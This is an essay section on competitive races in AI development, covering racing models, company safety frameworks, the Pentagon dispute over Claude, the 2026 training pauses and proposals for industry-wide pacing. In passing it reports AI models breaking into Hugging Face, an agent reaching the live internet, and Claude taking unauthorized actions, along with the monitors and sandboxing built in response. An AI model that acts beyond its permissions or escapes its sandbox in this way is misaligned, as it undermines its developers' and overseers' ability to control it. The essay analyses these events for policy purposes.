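### When customers can punish a careless developer

A team in this model loses nothing by being careless unless it wins and causes a disaster. Later work, beginning with *To regulate or not* (2019), treats the race as many rounds of development in which careful teams pay a cost and move more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a market that two developers share in each round in proportion to their speed. If customers find out that a developer has ignored safety, it then sells nothing.

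Suppose the market is worth 10 per round, precautions cost 1, and a careless developer is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Two careful developers earn 5 − 1 = 4 each. If one becomes careless, it takes 60% of the market and earns 6, or nothing if customers find out. If the probability of being found out is p, it expects to earn 6(1 − p), which is more than 4 only when p is below one third. Above that, it expects to earn less in each round than it would by staying careful, so competition for customers can support safety. However, a large enough prize for finishing first would outweigh the lost sales.

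In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended strongly on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead. Those behind chose the unsafe option more often. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the results.

One developer might keep its agents narrow while a rival sells general agents that work unsupervised. For ordinary products such as refund agents, the model of competition that includes customers fits better, because many suppliers can stay in business, none wins the whole market by being first, and a shop can switch suppliers after a bad month. The racing model fits better where being first might be decisive, such as in building agents that automate AI research.

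Even there, the narrow developer's restraint can reduce the danger. If A promised to be completely safe, B would win with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster would be about 30% instead of 40% because B would not need to cut safety as far. But A would lose the race, and the result would be worth 0.35 to A instead of 0.6. If B made the promise instead, A could also be completely safe and still win. In both cases, the other team has to believe the promise.

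Many limits on scope also hold developers back much less than the model assumes. A spending cap in payment software, for example, hardly slows a developer down. In Hong and colleagues' tests, agents with enforced checks completed at least as many tasks as agents without them. The race gives developers the most reason to avoid limits that hold them back a lot, such as leaving general abilities out of an AI model or delaying its training.

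### Commitments that depend on rivals

In 2025 OpenAI wrote such a race into its own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards it requires before it releases models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases a system with high-risk abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

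- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

The third condition stops two companies that both follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other, since each has to keep stronger safeguards than the other. But if a third company has hardly any safeguards, both could weaken theirs to just above its level. The first condition is meant to prevent that, but it leaves a lot to judgement, because OpenAI could argue that its release adds little to an existing risk. The framework lists restricted permissions among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model, so limits on an agent's scope could be among the protections that OpenAI relaxes.

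Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced the safeguards that the policy required. In February 2026, *TIME* reported that a new version had dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic now distinguishes what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would still delay development, but only if it believed that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead.

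The racing model only partly supports Kaplan. In the example, a developer that stays careful and loses the race lowers the chance of disaster but leaves itself worse off. The model omits any good a careful company could do by staying near the front, such as studying the most capable AI systems or influencing the law. Anthropic's argument depends on these benefits, which are hard for outsiders to measure.

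### The Pentagon dispute

A customer can also press a developer to loosen its limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million and business with other defence contractors.

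Within hours of its rival's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement had similar limits on surveillance and weapons, but the company accepted wording that allows all lawful uses. A developer that insists on a limit can therefore lose the customer without preventing the use, if another developer accepts looser terms.

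The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

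Anthropic has kept growing despite the dispute, in which it lost one very large customer over a limit. Its annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai. The company might have grown even faster without the dispute.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first slowdown of the summer followed from its framework. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing, slowed development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The framework calls for a halt at the critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be at that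 level, and it slowed the work without stopping it altogether.

On August 18, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. The new monitoring also uses about 20% more computing for the work it covers, and OpenAI will pay for that itself rather than bill customers (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). Without spare chips, a job that used to take ten weeks would take twelve.

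The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Liu reports that its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones. Some commenters suspected that companies might cite safety when a training run was actually going badly, and outsiders had no good way to check.

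Anthropic initially said it didn't need to follow, telling Axios for *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. But on August 31 Anthropic disclosed that after its own incidents it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Given those dates, the reinforcement learning pause was probably already under way when Anthropic said it didn't need one.

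Some of Anthropic's costliest measures had begun in April, when it decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers from training to safeguards, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It has not said how much any of this cost. It did not describe most of this work publicly until August, so its rivals had little chance to respond with similar measures.

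OpenAI's next pause was broader. After an agent reached the live internet on September 20, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then, according to IANS, suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on October 1, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the return to training later that month. As a direct result, OpenAI lost up to eleven days of work on those models. No rival is publicly known to have stopped in response.

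Pauses can help even when rivals keep going. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next replaces it. A pause gives them some of that time back. Two weeks is not long, but both companies used their pauses to build monitors that they kept afterwards. OpenAI also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If it applies that rule, every large run will require safety work that companies racing in 2025 could skip.

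### The call for a common pace

Employees of the leading companies had asked for a collective solution before the pauses. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Signatures rose from 1,171 to 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

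The companies gave up very little by signing, because the letter called for the ability to slow down but committed nobody to use it. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a stronger demand, calling on the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year, partly because it had too much safety work to do. That postponed a chance to raise a lot of money, though OpenAI had large losses and may have had other reasons to wait.

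Anthropic committed to one of Amodei's proposals, giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Competitors can match this promise more easily than a pause because it doesn't stop their work. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution cautioned that such access remains voluntary and under the companies' control until they publish firm commitments.

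A common limit on the speed of AI development would be harder to agree on. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the rules for everyone. He also opposed exempting them from competition law to let them coordinate. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The White House also wants American companies to stay ahead of China.

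Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September, is closer to a limit on scope. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. According to *THE Journal*'s *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft has lost almost nothing by the draft so far, but it will lose out when a customer's task fails under its rules and succeeds with a rival's agent. It is too early to say whether rivals will adopt anything similar.

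### When restraint pays

Some customers will choose an agent because it stops at its limits, even when that leaves a task unfinished. A shop would prefer an agent that occasionally passes a refund to staff over one that opens the accounting system to complete it. Worries about reliability and security are a major obstacle to wider use of agents, so a supplier that can show its limits work can use that as a selling point. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted by Huamani and Chan, compares this with airlines, which people judge by whether their planes arrive on time and don't crash.

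But customers can only reward restraint they can see, and Staufer and colleagues found little public information about agents' safeguards. This suggests that p is low in the model with customers. Outside evaluators and mandatory incident reports would raise p.

Liability can make narrow agents more profitable even if customers never compare safeguards. Suppose a supplier earns an extra $10 a month from each shop by selling a broad agent instead of a narrow one, and that each shop's broad agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance each month of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $25 a month per shop. The broad agent is more profitable for the supplier if the shop or its customers bear the whole loss, but the narrow agent is more profitable if the law makes the supplier pay more than 40% of it. Liability fails for losses that nobody can trace to the agent, and for catastrophes, because a company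 can't lose more than it owns.

Regulation can change the race by applying the same limit to everyone. In the earlier example of teams A and B, the race left A with a safety level of 0.6. A legal minimum of 0.5 would help even though A is already above it, because B could no longer threaten to go lower. A could then raise its own level to 0.8 and still win, which would cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 20%. With a minimum of 0.7, A could be completely safe and still win. The calculation assumes that regulators can measure safety and that the rule applies to every serious competitor, including those abroad.

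This may be one reason developers ask for rules. If a law requires a safeguard, a developer can't drop it just because a competitor has none. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. Some obligations already exist, and in May OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI (2026)). Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, which is part of Gomez's concern about rules that the leading laboratories design.

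### Where the record departs from the models

The companies' reasoning often closely resembles the racing model. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China, or they will be overtaken. In the model, too, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Under Anthropic's revised policy, delay also depends on the company being in front, and under OpenAI's clause, its safeguards depend on a rival's conduct, much as the players' did in the experiment.

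The companies' behaviour fits the models less well. OpenAI paused while a rival was earning far more, although players who were behind tended to take more risks. OpenAI may have considered itself ahead in technical progress, which revenue doesn't measure. More likely, the mismatch arises because the models leave out small accidents. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the first sign of danger is the disaster itself. In 2026 the companies had warnings that were embarrassing and alarming but not catastrophic, and some of the harm fell on them immediately.

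The models also treat safety as a single quantity that a team raises or lowers, but a company's written commitments and its conduct can move in opposite directions. In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, yet it then paused various activities during much of the spring and summer. A company's policy, even a reassuring one, is therefore an unreliable guide to what it will do under pressure.

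The sharpest conflict is over how much companies should disclose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams generally take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but nearly every proposal for pacing requires companies to reveal more. The model doesn't include binding agreements, though, and no company will keep an agreement for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Evaluators could ease the conflict by reporting whether a company's safeguards work without revealing how close it is to its next model.

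The models also do not distinguish slowing down from narrowing what a system does. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, isolated their tests and added monitors, then went back to developing general-purpose models. "Neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Competition in 2026 still allowed delays of days or weeks and expensive monitoring. None of the leading companies switched from building general agents to building narrow ones, so the record does not show how much business a company would lose by doing so.
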